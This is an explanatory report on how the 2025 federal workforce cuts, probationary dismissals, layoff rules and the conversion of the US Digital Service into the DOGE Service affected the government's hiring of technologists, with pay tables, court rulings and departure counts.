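# Political turnover, the 2025 federal workforce cuts and the recruitment of technologists in the United States

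## What government offered technologists before 2025

The United States federal government employs about 2.3 million civilians, and information technology is one of the most common occupations among them. Agencies compete for technologists (software engineers, data scientists, AI researchers, security specialists, designers and product managers) with software companies, banks, contractors and universities. They rarely offer the highest salary, so for decades they recruited mainly by offering jobs that were hard to lose and work that mattered to the public.

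Political turnover put those grounds in doubt in 2025. The term here means a change of president or agency leadership and the changes in staff and priorities that follow. Some 317,000 people left the government that year, according to the official count reported in *Under Trump, 317,000 workers are out of the government* (Hsu, 2025). Within a year the government was recruiting technologists again. Whether they will come depends partly on how they now weigh the risk of losing the job against its pay and purpose.

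The number of federal technologists may fall because staff leave, because outsiders stop applying, or because agencies open so few posts and fill them so slowly that willing applicants never start work. Of these, only a drop in applications bears directly on what outsiders think of the job.

### The old bargain

Hsu describes the federal job of 2024 as offering security, mostly solid benefits, and a chance to serve. It paid less than private-sector work, at least for people with degrees. The Congressional Budget Office's *Comparing the Compensation of Federal and Private-Sector Employees in 2022* (2024) compared federal workers with private-sector workers of similar education, occupation, experience and location. Federal workers with a bachelor's degree earned about 10 percent less than their counterparts, those with a master's degree 17 percent less, and those with a doctorate or professional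 degree 29 percent less. Between 2011 and 2015, federal workers with a bachelor's degree had earned 5 percent more by the same comparison, but lawmakers then kept general pay rises below private-sector wage growth.

Most white-collar federal salaries follow the General Schedule, a scale of 15 grades with ten steps in each. Agencies often start people with a master's degree at GS-9, while GS-14 is for senior specialists. The table compares federal pay rates for Washington with national wages for May 2024. The federal rates come from *Salary Table 2024-DCB* (2024) by the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency. The national wages come from two Bureau of Labor Statistics career guides, *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* and *Computer and Information Research Scientists*.

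| Position | Annual pay, 2024 |
|---|---|
| GS-9, first step | $68,405 |
| GS-14, first step | $139,395 |
| GS-14, top step | $181,216 |
| Ceiling of the scale | $191,900 |
| Software developers, median | $133,080 |
| Software developers at software publishers, median | $149,990 |
| Software developers, top tenth | above $211,450 |
| Research computer scientists in federal government, median | $123,340 |
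| Research computer scientists at software publishers, median | $237,990 |

Federal pay fell furthest short of industry pay at the beginning and end of a career. A GS-9 starting salary in Washington, one of the more expensive places to live, was below $79,850, the 10th-percentile wage for developers nationwide. In mid-career, a new GS-14 earned more than the median developer. But federal pay then reached its cap, at about the point where the best-paid people in industry began to earn much more.

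How federal pay compared also depended on where else a person might work. Software publishers paid research computer scientists nearly twice the federal median, but employed only 6 percent of these scientists, while the federal government employed 29 percent. Computer systems design firms paid $166,620, a gap of about a quarter with the federal median. Universities paid $85,290, so an academic could get a raise by moving to a federal laboratory.

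Benefits narrowed the gap with private-sector pay. Counting pensions, health insurance and paid leave, the Congressional Budget Office found that federal workers with a bachelor's degree received 5 percent more in total compensation than their private-sector counterparts, although those with doctorates or professional degrees still received 22 percent less. Retirement income accounts for most of the advantage in benefits, but employees need five years of federal service to qualify for the pension, so an engineer who left after two years got little from the retirement benefits.

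Federal jobs were also more secure. In 2022, federal workers spent an average of 0.6 percent of the year, or about two days, unemployed because of job loss, while comparable private-sector workers spent 1.3 percent, or about five days. The averages are small because few people lost a job; those who did were out of work for about 40 weeks. In 2010, after the financial crisis, the figures were 1.7 and 5.0 percent, so the federal advantage was larger when other work was harder to find.

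In these estimates, 0.4 percent of people with doctorates or professional degrees were unemployed after losing a job, in both sectors. So the group that gave up the most pay got no measurable job protection in return, at least in a year of unusually low unemployment. The estimates also leave out people whose temporary jobs had run their term, as many technologists' federal jobs normally did.

### How a federal job can end

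Agencies can dismiss employees most quickly during probation. This typically lasts one year for new employees in the competitive service, which includes most federal jobs and follows standard hiring rules. In the excepted service, which is exempt from those rules, the equivalent trial period often lasts one or two years, according to *Identifying Probationers and Their Rights*, published by the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals. Under the rules before 2025, an agency dismissing a probationer for poor work had only to give written notice of its reasons and the date the dismissal would take effect.

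A fired probationer could appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board only by alleging that the agency had acted because of partisan politics or marital status. Even then, the board could not decide whether the agency's stated reason was correct, as its report *Probationary Employees* explains. Excepted-service staff in a trial period generally lacked even this limited right to appeal.

To remove a permanent employee for misconduct after probation, an agency must show "such cause as will promote the efficiency of the service", the standard in the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Civil Service Reform Act*, the agency must give 30 days' written notice, allow the employee to bring a lawyer and reply orally and in writing, and then issue a decision with reasons.

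On appeal the agency has to prove that the misconduct probably happened, that it bears on the work of the service and that the penalty is reasonable. If it fails, the board can order reinstatement with back pay. Because the statute allows removal only for cause or unacceptable performance, courts treat the job as a kind of property, which the government cannot take away without due process. This is the protection people usually have in mind when they call federal work secure. (Schedule Policy/Career, a category that an executive order established in January 2025 and an OPM rule put into effect in 2026, withdraws it from career staff in jobs judged to influence policy.)

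A reduction in force (RIF) is a layoff in which an agency abolishes positions for an organizational reason, such as a reorganization or a shortage of money. The agency may not use a RIF to remove a particular person. The Congressional Research Service's *Reductions in Force (RIFs)* (2025) describes the rules as of that February. Agencies grouped interchangeable jobs within one part of the organization and ranked the people in them, first by type of appointment, then by veterans' preference, length of service and performance ratings.

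Federal layoff rules gave the most protection to career staff past probation. Probationers and permanent staff who had not yet completed the three years required for career tenure came next, followed by people on fixed terms. Agencies released people from the lowest group first, normally with 60 days' notice. A career employee whose job was cut could sometimes "bump" someone in a lower group and take that person's job. Good performance ratings helped only slightly, so an excellent engineer hired the previous year would usually be laid off before a mediocre one with ten years' service.

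Those rules have since changed. In *Final Regulations on Reduction in Force* (2026), OPM's director, Scott Kupor, told agencies that for layoff notices issued from 2 September 2026, performance is the top factor in ranking staff, and those in their initial probation are not ranked. Layoff and probation appeals now go to OPM instead of the board, as the Office of Personnel Management's *New OPM Appeals Programs* (2026) explains.

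Finally, a job can end because its term expires. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary and Term Employment*, a term appointment lasts more than one year and usually no more than four, and the first year is probationary. The appointment ends automatically on its expiry date, and the agency does not have to give a reason because expiry does not count as removal.

A newly hired technologist faced nearly all of these risks at once. An agency could dismiss them summarily during their first year or two, they would be among the first to lose their jobs in a layoff, and they did not yet have strong protection against removal. If the job was a term appointment, it also had a set end date.

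### Tours of duty

By design, many technologists never got beyond that stage. The Obama administration founded the US Digital Service (USDS), a White House technology unit, in 2014. Its October 2021 recruiting page, *Apply to USDS*, offered a "tour-of-service" that usually lasted one or two years and never more than four, with pay of no more than $172,500. Also in 2014, the General Services Administration, which handles federal buildings and purchasing, started an in-house software consultancy called 18F.

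18F's *Hiring Authorities*, a handbook page archived on 20 January 2025, lists the ways 18F and its parent unit hired. They included Schedule A(r), an excepted-service authority for terms of one to four years, and an authority that brought IT specialists directly into the competitive service for at most eight years. Schedule A(r) was convenient for managers, who did not have to post the job on the government's main hiring site. But employees hired this way earned no competitive status and, according to the Truman Foundation's *Hiring Authority*, no right to any further federal job.

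The length of the term mattered more than a recruit might have noticed. Excepted-service staff generally gained full appeal rights after two years of continuous service, but not under an appointment limited to two years or less. Someone on a two-year term would therefore leave without ever having had them. Someone on a four-year term could acquire them halfway through and keep them until the end date, when they ceased to be of use. (Veterans with hiring preference qualified after one year.)

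In 2022, OPM raised the limit on fixed-term appointments from four years to ten for information technology, engineering, mathematics and some scientific jobs. It explained in the Federal Register that the work is project-based and that people in these fields change employers more often. Ten-year terms would also let agencies use their own staff on long projects where they had relied on contractors.

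Technologists also had routes into permanent work. The U.S. Digital Corps' *The Opportunity* advertised a two-year fellowship for people starting out, with promotion to GS-12 at the end and possible conversion to a career post. But the Tech Talent Project's *Federal Government Hiring Playbook*, a guide for technologists, treated tours of duty as one of the two basic kinds of federal job, alongside the career civil service.

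Before 2025, the job security of many federal technologists depended more on custom than on law, so they could lose it without any change in the statute. They could expect to finish a term if they did the work, and perhaps to have it renewed, because agencies did not ordinarily dismiss new staff in bulk.

All this recruiting did little to make the workforce younger. People aged 20 to 29 made up 8 percent of federal employees outside the Postal Service in March 2024, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Distribution of federal workforce by age*. An earlier Federal News Network count put just under 7 percent of federal staff under 30, compared with 19.7 percent in the private sector. Max Stier, head of the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service, said in Nextgov's *Trump’s Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline* (2026) that the share under 30 fell from 8.9 to 7.9 percent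 during 2025. Kupor made a similar complaint in Fortune (2026), where he put early-career staff, defined by years of experience, at about 7 percent of the federal workforce and more than 20 percent of the American workforce.

According to Federal News Network, agencies offered 60,000 paid internships in 2010 and 4,000 in 2020, so the shortage of young staff does not show that young people rejected government work. Retention was also poor. Close to 12 percent of entry-level employees under 30 left in fiscal year 2021, according to an analysis in the University of Pittsburgh's *An effort to recruit a new generation of employees includes job fairs* (2024). The problem was at least a decade old when the 2025 cuts began, and any effect of those cuts added to it.

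### Insecurity, pay or mission

One view is that insecurity now outweighs other considerations for technologists thinking about government jobs. *Government can't attract tech talent while Trump is pushing them out*, written in 2025 by a data scientist who had just left the AI Corps of the Department of Homeland Security, argues that recruiting technologists was already hard, and that better job titles and faster hiring could do little once the main selling points, mission and stability, were damaged. The data scientist had recruited others into government and asked, "Who would risk that again?" If this view is right, applications should fall even where pay holds steady, and agencies should have to pay noticeably more to fill the same jobs.

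The older view is that pay matters most in recruiting technologists, as it did before mass dismissals became a concern. Denis McDonough, then secretary of veterans affairs, said in January 2024 that the government had to "get more competitive on salary" and that his department was working with OPM on special rates for IT experts. On this view, a high enough salary will fill even an insecure post, since software companies routinely hire people into jobs without tenure.

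Others believe that mission is still the main motivation. "The talent that I know today, they want to make a difference," Stier said in the same University of Pittsburgh article. People motivated mainly by the work would probably tolerate low pay and risk, but they would apply only to agencies whose work they value, and their choices would change with each administration.

The record before 2025 is not enough to decide between these claims, because it mostly covers people who took government jobs. Anyone who joined USDS for two years had already accepted a capped salary and a short term. Their decisions show a good deal about how the mission appealed to them, but almost nothing about the engineers who turned down the same offer. The claims can also hold for different groups, since a new graduate with no dependents may weigh a dismissal differently from a security specialist with a mortgage.

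The word "insecurity" is too broad to describe how a change of government can affect recruitment. The Homeland Security data scientist's account includes four separate deterrents.

*Fear of dismissal* grew because agencies had fired probationary employees en masse while falsely citing their performance, so good work did not protect people. *Fear that the work will be undone* grew because cancelled contracts left tools the government had built without support. For someone on a short tour, the finished tool may be most of the reward. *Dislike of the new mission or leadership* can drive out people whose own jobs are safe. The author resigned partly because those in charge seemed "actively hostile" to productive work. *Doubt that promises will be kept* arose when a job that had been fully remote at hiring suddenly required a commute of at least 75 minutes each way.

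These problems call for different remedies. Higher pay or severance can compensate for the risk of dismissal, and stronger appeal rights can reduce it, but neither will restore a cancelled project. Dislike of the leadership depends on who is leading, and an administration that repels some technologists will attract others. Doubt about promises may be the hardest to overcome, because a candidate who no longer believes the employer will also discount the usual remedy, a better offer.

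## The 2025 firings and the loss of technology staff

Custom, more than law, had protected the jobs of new federal technologists, and that custom ended within four weeks of Donald Trump's second inauguration on 20 January 2025. The administration froze most hiring, offered staff paid leave if they resigned, and had agencies dismiss their newest employees and plan layoffs. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led for its first four months, drove much of this.

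### Paid leave for resigning

On 28 January OPM announced the deferred resignation program, widely known as the "Fork in the Road". Employees who agreed to leave by 30 September could stop work and keep their full salary and benefits until then, which gave them up to eight months of paid leave. Those due to retire by the end of the year could stay on the payroll until they did. Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year* quotes the offer email's warning that "we cannot give you full assurance regarding the certainty of your position".

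Agencies refused some requests for deferred resignation. Liz Goggin, a Veterans Affairs social worker whom Hsu interviewed, applied twice, was refused both times, and quit anyway. *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, draws on records from 22 large agencies. Those agencies approved about 144,000 deferred resignations in the first half of 2025, and about 129,000 people had left under the program by early January 2026. Some of the others had changed their minds or taken early retirement instead, and agencies withdrew some approvals to avoid critical vacancies.

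The program has survived in court so far. Law360's *1st Circ. Wary Of Reinstating 'Fork In The Road' Suit* reported that in 2026 a judge on the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, questioned what would happen if a court struck the program down more than a year after workers had accepted its offer.

### The February dismissals

On inauguration day OPM's acting director, Charles Ezell, gave agencies four days to list all their probationary employees and told them to decide promptly whom to keep. He pointed out that such employees have limited rights of appeal, according to a timeline by the Economic Policy Institute. OPM then asked for updated lists as often as daily and told agencies to explain why they wanted to keep anyone.

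On 12 February OPM sent agencies a template dismissal letter and told them to finish the firings by the end of the next day, a deadline it later moved to 17 February. Agencies fired 25,406 probationary employees in less than a month, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025).

In the letter, the agency told every recipient that it had made its finding "based on your performance". OPM insisted that each notice cite poor performance or conduct, but said that earlier appraisals need not have recorded any. In its internal emails, however, OPM wrote that agencies were to dismiss the probationers they had not identified as "mission-critical", a designation that depended mainly on the job and hardly at all on the employee's performance.

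In January the chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, told OPM that the board had decided to keep all 20 of its probationers. In February the chair emailed again to say that 13 of them were working on the fatal air collision near Washington's Reagan National Airport and others on a crash in Philadelphia and a bridge collapse in Baltimore. An OPM adviser replied that it was "[f]ine to exempt them". Neither of the chair's emails discussed anyone's performance.

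### The layoffs

Formal layoffs came last and removed the fewest people. An executive order of 11 February required agencies to prepare large-scale reductions in force. In April the Department of Health and Human Services centralized its IT staff and removed a group of senior IT and cybersecurity leaders in a restructuring, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology.

Lawsuits delayed many other plans. A federal court in California paused large layoffs at about 20 agencies until the Supreme Court lifted the pause. Agencies issued roughly 4,000 more layoff notices during the government shutdown that October, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration’s Radical Personnel Cuts Bypassed Congress and Lacked Transparency*. The California court blocked these too, and in November Congress cancelled them and barred new layoffs until 30 January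 2026. The unions and the administration later reached a settlement in principle, which still needed the Justice Department's approval when Law360 published *Unions, Feds Reach Deal In Gov't Shutdown Layoffs Suit*.

Counts of completed layoffs vary widely. The 22 agencies in GAO's count reported 6,331. The Partnership for Public Service's *The Federal Workforce One Year into the Trump Administration* found 10,436, partly because it included the US Agency for International Development, which the administration dismantled. Kupor, OPM's director, put the number at 17,000 in December 2025, before OPM published detailed records. Even the lowest count is more than 20 times the number of people the government laid off in any fiscal year of the previous decade, which never exceeded 300.

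### What happened to the AI recruits

Probation depends on how recently someone started in their post, so a mass dismissal of probationary employees falls hardest on the kinds of staff an agency has recently hired. In 2024, many agencies were hiring AI specialists.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had started a "National AI Talent Surge", according to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *AI Talent Surge Progress Report* (2024). Applications for AI-related federal jobs in the first months of 2024 were more than double those in the same period of recent years, according to Federal News Network's *White House looks to add 500 AI experts to federal workforce by 2025* (2024). Agencies had hired over 150 AI experts by that April. The drive had brought in more than 200 technologists by July, as Government Executive's *Agencies get creative to recruit AI experts* (2024) reported,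 and 250 AI practitioners by October. Frazier's *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (2025) reports that the task force planned to add more than 500 others by September 2025.

Nearly all of these people had been in their jobs for less than 18 months when the February dismissals began, so many were still in a probationary or trial period. About a quarter of the federal job listings since 2016 that asked for AI skills were posted in 2024 or later, according to Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026). The rest were older, so the government also had AI staff who were harder to dismiss.

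Most of the recruits soon lost or left their jobs. Former officials interviewed for *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* (Bennett, 2025) said that DOGE had fired hundreds of recent technology hires who were on probation or fixed terms. Others went when DOGE took over USDS and when the General Services Administration closed 18F. Angelica Quirarte, who helped recruit about 250 AI experts in less than a year, estimated in April 2025 that about 10 percent of them still worked for the government.

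That would be about 25 people. The estimate comes from one well-placed recruiter, and it combines people agencies fired with people who resigned, such as Quirarte, who left after 23 days under the new administration. But no official count has replaced it, and the other former officials Bennett interviewed agreed that most of the recruits had gone.

In early April 2025, soon after the dismissals, Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, told agencies to concentrate on recruiting people who had designed and deployed AI systems. Some of the dismissed recruits had been doing similar work, using AI to shorten waits at Social Security and to help veterans track their medical care.

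### The court cases

Unions, private organizations and the State of Washington sued OPM in San Francisco on 19 February 2025. They argued that OPM had no power to order other agencies to fire anyone. Judge William Alsup issued a temporary order in their favor, and on 4 March OPM added a disclaimer to its January memo that firing decisions belonged to the agencies.

Alsup was not convinced. At a hearing on 13 March, which Ezell did not attend, he told the government's lawyers that "cross-examination would reveal the truth", as Michigan Public (2025) reported. He ordered six agencies to reinstate their probationary employees. A second federal judge also ordered reinstatement in a separate case brought by Maryland and other states, and the two orders together covered about 20 agencies.

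In an emergency ruling, the Supreme Court paused Alsup's order without deciding whether the firings were lawful. The Fourth Circuit suspended the Maryland order and ruled in September that the states lacked standing, meaning they were not the right parties to sue. The Maryland court then dismissed the case.

Some reinstated workers lost their jobs again. The Commerce Department fired Keri Murphy, an administrative employee, just after she had received an award for outstanding performance. It took her back under a court order, then dismissed her again when an appeals court suspended that order. *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (Zhang, 2026) found that some people at the science agencies went through several rounds of firing and reinstatement, and that some who had been on leave since their reinstatement did not return to work until December.

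Alsup gave final judgment on 12 September 2025. The main dispute was over who had made the firing decisions. The government argued that agencies had acted on their own, noting that the Justice Department had kept all of its probationary employees. Alsup replied that the department had needed OPM's permission to do so. The government also argued that the template letter was optional, but Alsup answered that OPM had repeatedly told agencies to use it and to cite performance. He also found that a government lawyer had fabricated a quotation from an OPM email by joining a real phrase to words that appeared nowhere in the exchange.

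The US District Court for the Northern District of California held that Congress had given each agency the power to fire its own employees, and that OPM had unlawfully taken over that power. It also held that the stated reason for the firings was false. The government's own record contained no mention of performance problems among those dismissed under the directive.

Alsup nevertheless did not order the agencies to reinstate anyone, explaining that the Supreme Court would evidently overrule such an order, that the workers had found other jobs, and that many of their old posts no longer existed. Instead, he required most of the agencies in the case to correct their files and tell each dismissed probationary worker in writing, "You were not terminated on the basis of your personal performance." An agency could avoid this only by swearing that it had assessed the worker individually, and documenting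 how. The correction mattered to technologists looking for work because a dismissal for poor performance can deter employers.

By the end of August 2026, the government had asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse Alsup's ruling, arguing that OPM had acted within its authority, that the court lacked jurisdiction, and that the workers were "simply out of luck", according to Law360's *25K Workers 'Out Of Luck'*.

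Interior fired about 1,700 probationary workers and Homeland Security fired 313. Former employees of both departments also took their cases to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which ruled that it had no jurisdiction. Doubleday (2026) reported in *Fired DHS, Interior probationary workers challenge MSPB ruling* that they asked the Federal Circuit in July 2026 to overturn that decision. Their lawyers argue that the firings were really layoffs, that the agencies should therefore have followed the layoff rules, and that the board should be able to check whether they did.

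### How many technologists left, and from where

OPM's records show that 352,285 federal employees left between 20 January and 31 December 2025, more than the 317,000 Kupor had projected before the year ended. Of those who left, 19,519 worked in IT management, computer science, computer engineering, data science or telecommunications. The government hired few replacements, so the net loss of technology staff was 17,228.

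The difference between those figures implies that only about 2,300 technologists joined, and that more than eight left for each one who did. Across GAO's 22 agencies, about three employees of all kinds left for each new hire, so hiring fell further behind departures in technology than overall. The hiring freeze exempted immigration enforcement, national security and public safety, and much of the hiring that continued was in law enforcement.

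MeriTalk broke down a slightly smaller group, the 17,074 departing staff in IT management and telecommunications, by how they left. Of these, 8,910, or 52 percent, took deferred resignation, and agencies laid off 435. The remaining 7,729 left in other ways, such as ordinary resignation, retirement or dismissal.

The next table shows the agencies with the most deferred resignations or layoffs in these occupations, according to MeriTalk. A dash means MeriTalk gave no number. The last column, from GAO, shows the change in each agency's entire workforce between December 2024 and January 2026.

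| Agency | IT and telecom deferred resignations | IT and telecom layoffs | Change in all staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | 3,357 | – | −10.7% |
| Treasury | 1,462 | – | −26.1% |
| Agriculture | 643 | – | −17.7% |
| Veterans Affairs | 600 | – | −7.3% |
| Health and Human Services | – | 150 | −19.6% |
| State | – | 82 | −13.4% |
| General Services Administration | – | 46 | −36.8% |
| Education | – | 45 | −45.6% |

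Defense had the most deferred resignations largely because it is so big. The Treasury stands out more because it had less than a sixth of Defense's civilian staff but more than two-fifths as many deferred resignations among IT and telecom workers.

An agency can keep its headcount and still lose much of its technical staff. Homeland Security hired more than 25,000 people during the year and shrank by less than 1 percent overall, yet it was among the six departments and agencies that lost the most IT management staff.

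### How voluntary the exits were

Kupor said that the overwhelming majority of departures in 2025 were voluntary. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Workforce’s Toll After a Year of DOGE and Trump* (2025) puts involuntary exits at about 24,000 out of 317,000, which makes 92 percent voluntary. The Partnership for Public Service called the same departures a "forced exodus", according to FedManager's *OPM Reports 317,000 Fed Departures in 2025, DoD Largest Drop in Number*.

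In GAO's later figures, resignations and retirements make up 83 percent of exits. Another 14 percent were terminations or removals, although these include temporary appointments that expired. Layoffs account for less than 3 percent of exits among IT and telecom staff, so most technologists who left are recorded as having chosen to leave.

Many federal employees leave in any year. The 317,000 exits were about 50 percent more than the annual average in Trump's first term, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, which implies that about 210,000 would have been normal. Kupor attributed 129,000 departures to routine attrition. The deferred resignation program must also have paid some people who were already planning to leave.

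But an exit recorded as voluntary can still result from fear of dismissal. Former employees told Nextgov/FCW that they had quit because of toxic workplaces, or because they faced layoffs if they refused the offer. GAO's records list only 2,235 people as having resigned or retired in place of a removal or demotion. That category would not normally include an engineer who accepted deferred resignation after watching the agency fire a junior colleague.

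The timing supports the account given by those who left. The email offering deferred resignation warned of uncertainty, and the mass dismissals followed about two weeks later. Several agencies then offered further rounds of deferred resignation to staff who had seen the dismissals. Courts and Congress later stopped many of the planned layoffs, but staff deciding in the spring could not have counted on that. The small number of technologists laid off therefore understates the risk their colleagues had reason to fear.

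Dismissal records are also hard to interpret. Agencies told GAO they terminated 6,697 probationary employees in all of 2025, about a quarter of the number fired in February alone. Reinstatement probably explains much of the gap, since anyone who was reinstated and then resigned would count as a resignation. The Partnership for Public Service's *Latest FedScope data offers a glimpse into federal workforce changes under DOGE* notes that OPM had also moved dismissals for performance or misconduct into "other separations", together with deaths, in an earlier release.

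The resignations were therefore voluntary in procedure, but that label is a poor guide to why people left. Some technologists resigned because the offer was good, others because they felt threatened, and many probably for both reasons. Exit records don't show how many of the 8,910 deferred resignations had each motive.

### The administration's case and the reported damage

Supporters of the cuts thought the government was too large and too resistant to change for gradual reform to work. Fortune (2025) reported that Musk argued for deleting whole agencies, because otherwise it would be "easy for the weed to grow back". Supporters also argued that the cuts would save money. Veterans Affairs expected to save $98 million a year by dismissing more than 1,000 probationary employees, and promised to spend the savings on services for veterans, according to The Washington Times (2025). Kupor said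 the aim was to reduce the cost of providing services, and that the number of employees mattered less.

Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, applied similar reasoning to technology staff. Asked in January 2026 whether losing so many had been a mistake, Barbaccia conceded "quite a bit of disruption" but said that "Disruption is not intrinsically a bad thing". Barbaccia said there had been no major system disruptions and that the outcome remained to be seen. Kupor added that the shortage of technical skills long predated the administration.

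Nextgov/FCW reported that the departures had stalled the overhaul of a public health system that tracks diseases such as tuberculosis, and had slowed the modernization of tax systems at the Internal Revenue Service. They had also put a health benefits program for postal workers at risk of operational failure.

These reports are consistent with Barbaccia's statement, which was about systems going down. A tax system can keep running for years after the staff hired to replace it have left, so a first year without failures is weak evidence that the government could do without them. The project delays are already harmful, though less so than the collapse some critics feared.

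The payroll figures may also overstate the savings. The government paid many thousands of employees for months of leave. Former officials told Bennett that agencies might now have to buy the missing AI expertise from more expensive outside firms. By early 2026, the six departments and agencies that had lost the most IT management staff were all advertising IT jobs.

Another possible defense of the cuts is that they removed people whose caution about AI was holding the administration back. Frazier considered this argument in February 2025, when the government planned to dismiss 497 probationary employees at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the parent agency of the AI Safety Institute. He answered that the agency's staff do technical work under policies that others set, and that the administration would need such people for its own AI plans.

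### From departures to applicants

Former officials expected the firings to put off recruits. Deirdre Mulligan, who led the White House's national AI office under Biden, told Bennett that many people would surely "think twice" about government work. Kupor, who was recruiting for the current administration, answered "unequivocally no" when asked whether the year's headlines had hurt recruitment. The departure figures cannot show which of them was right.

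The people who left had accepted federal jobs on the old terms, and some had given up higher pay for job security that they then lost. People outside government may care less about job security, or may never have believed that federal jobs offered it. The low number of technologists hired in 2025 is weak evidence of how many wanted federal jobs, because a hiring freeze keeps out even willing candidates.

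Some technologists who left government are still open to returning. Goggin still checks the government's job site. Murphy, who was fired twice, told Hsu that she would love to return, but "not under this administration." She objected to the people in charge, so a safer contract or a higher salary might not change her mind.

The firings gave outsiders new information about the risk of taking a federal job. After February 2025, candidates knew that agencies had dismissed thousands of recruits without looking at their work. After September, they also knew that fired workers could win in court and have their personnel files corrected but still not get their jobs back.

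## The US Digital Service becomes the US DOGE Service, and 18F closes

Across the government, it is hard to separate the technologists who left in 2025 because they feared dismissal from those who left because they disliked what their jobs had become. Motives are easier to examine at the US Digital Service, where a group of engineers and product managers resigned about five weeks after the inauguration and published their reasons. Meanwhile, other technologists were joining the same office to work with Elon Musk.

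### Two small units with large reputations

When Healthcare.gov, the federal health insurance website, crashed at its launch, the government responded by creating USDS. The unit sent small teams into agencies to repair or build important systems. Its staff designed Direct File, the Internal Revenue Service's free online tax filing tool, and a State Department tool for tracking passport renewals, according to the Scripps News investigation *Inside DOGE's 'hostile takeover' of the US Digital Service*, which draws on interviews with seven current and former staff.

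Goldman (2025) reports in *Elon Musk overhauled the Obama-era Digital Services agency* that USDS recruited mostly from private companies, including Amazon and Google. Nearly all of these recruits took a significant pay cut. One former employee told Scripps News that "at some point, the techies get tired of getting rich" and want to work on problems that matter more. The unit let agencies take credit for most projects, so many people used its work without having heard of it. Some staff later thought this was a mistake.

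18F, the consultancy inside the General Services Administration (GSA), charged other agencies fees to help them buy and build software. By March 2024 it had completed 455 projects for 34 agencies, according to Federal News Network's *After rocky history, GSA shuts down 18F office* (2025). In its early years, however, inspectors found that it broke federal regulations and cost GSA more than it earned in fees. In 2023 GSA's inspector general found that 18F had misled agencies about Login.gov, a shared sign-in service that did not meet the federal standard for verifying identity. Federal News Network added that 18F had since won back some of the agencies' trust.

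USDS reported 230 staff in August 2024, according to GAO's *DOGE* (2026), and Scripps News' sources put the number at more than 160 when Trump took office. 18F had about 85 or 90. Their combined staff was small compared with the 19,519 technologists who left the government in 2025, but these were the units that had persuaded people in the software industry to consider government work.

### The executive order and the interviews

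Trump's order of 20 January 2025, *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (2025), renamed USDS the United States DOGE Service, keeping its initials. The unit moved out of the Office of Management and Budget, and its administrator reported to the White House chief of staff. The order also created the US DOGE Service Temporary Organization within the unit, to pursue an 18-month "DOGE agenda" and close on 4 July 2026. Each agency had to set up a DOGE team of at least four people, typically a leader, an engineer, a human resources specialist and a lawyer.

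The order told USDS to improve government software and make agencies' systems work together, which was work its staff already knew well. It contained nothing about layoffs. But a hiring freeze that Trump ordered at about the same time gave the USDS administrator a part in planning a smaller workforce (Nextgov/FCW, *U.S. Digital Service employees are being re-interviewed under DOGE transition*, 2025).

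Many people connected with USDS were hopeful at first. Mikey Dickerson, its first administrator, was surprised at how closely the order matched a "wish list" from the unit's early days. Mina Hsiang, its most recent permanent head, called the order "a meaningful opportunity if taken the right way". A serving employee told Scripps News that "in many ways, the new folks look like us", meaning that both groups wanted to bring private-sector skills into government. The change of president and the new name were evidently not enough to make people leave.

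The interviews began the next day. Staff received an email from an unfamiliar address telling them to book 15-minute calls with the DOGE team, and some suspected phishing. The interviewers, mostly men in their twenties, declined to give their last names. When asked about his security clearance, one replied, "This is a one-way interview." They asked staff what made them exceptional, which colleagues might not be worth keeping, and whether they would move to Washington. Some staff also had to complete technical assessments. Former employees who had worked at USDS during the two previous changes of president told Nextgov/FCW that neither incoming administration had re-interviewed existing staff.

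Staff thought the interviewers were more interested in their politics than in their work, although a new administration could reasonably want to know who worked for it and how good they were. Itir Cole, who led a USDS project at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), told Scripps News that the interviewers never asked about the results of the team's work and seemed to be checking "political ideology and loyalty".

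At a meeting the following week, staff heard that "the agency you joined no longer exists", according to Goldman. When an employee asked about future recruiting, a DOGE human resources representative urged people to take the deferred resignation offer. The acting administrator left on 6 February, and for almost three weeks staff did not know who was in charge. On 25 February the White House named Amy Gleason, a health technology executive who had worked at USDS before. According to a sworn statement cited by GAO, Gleason was appointed on 18 February, a week before staff learned of it.

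### The dismissals and the joint resignation

On 14 February an anonymous DOGE account emailed dismissal notices to dozens of USDS employees. The notices read "USDS no longer has a need for your services", according to Nextgov/FCW's *21 legacy USDS staffers resign rather than work for DOGE* (2025). Unlike the template letter agencies sent to probationary employees that month, they did not blame the employee's performance. Estimates of the number dismissed range from 30 to 50, and *After Federal Workforce Cuts, DOGE Chief Says 'we Need to Hire'* puts it at about 50 out of 200.

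Few engineers were dismissed. *21 tech staffers quit from DOGE en masse* (Slodysko and Tau, 2025) reported that Musk tried to keep technical staff and that most of the people dismissed were designers, product managers, or human resources and contracting staff. The only engineer it identified among about 40 dismissals was Jonathan Kamens, who had endorsed Kamala Harris on a personal blog and criticized Musk in chats with colleagues. Kamens believes he was dismissed because of the endorsement. Musk did not respond to a request for comment, according to Michigan Public's *21 DOGE staffers resign, saying they won't help 'dismantle' public services* (2025).

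On 16 February DOGE began drawing the remaining staff into its own work. On 25 February, 21 of them resigned together in a letter to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Most were software engineers and product managers, and none put their names on the letter. "We will not lend our expertise to carry out or legitimize DOGE's actions," they wrote. They accused DOGE of mishandling sensitive data, breaking critical systems and firing technical experts, and said the January interviews had created security risks. CBS News' *21 DOGE staffers, whose employment predated Musk agency, resign* quotes them as saying the interviews were "designed to intimidate government employees".

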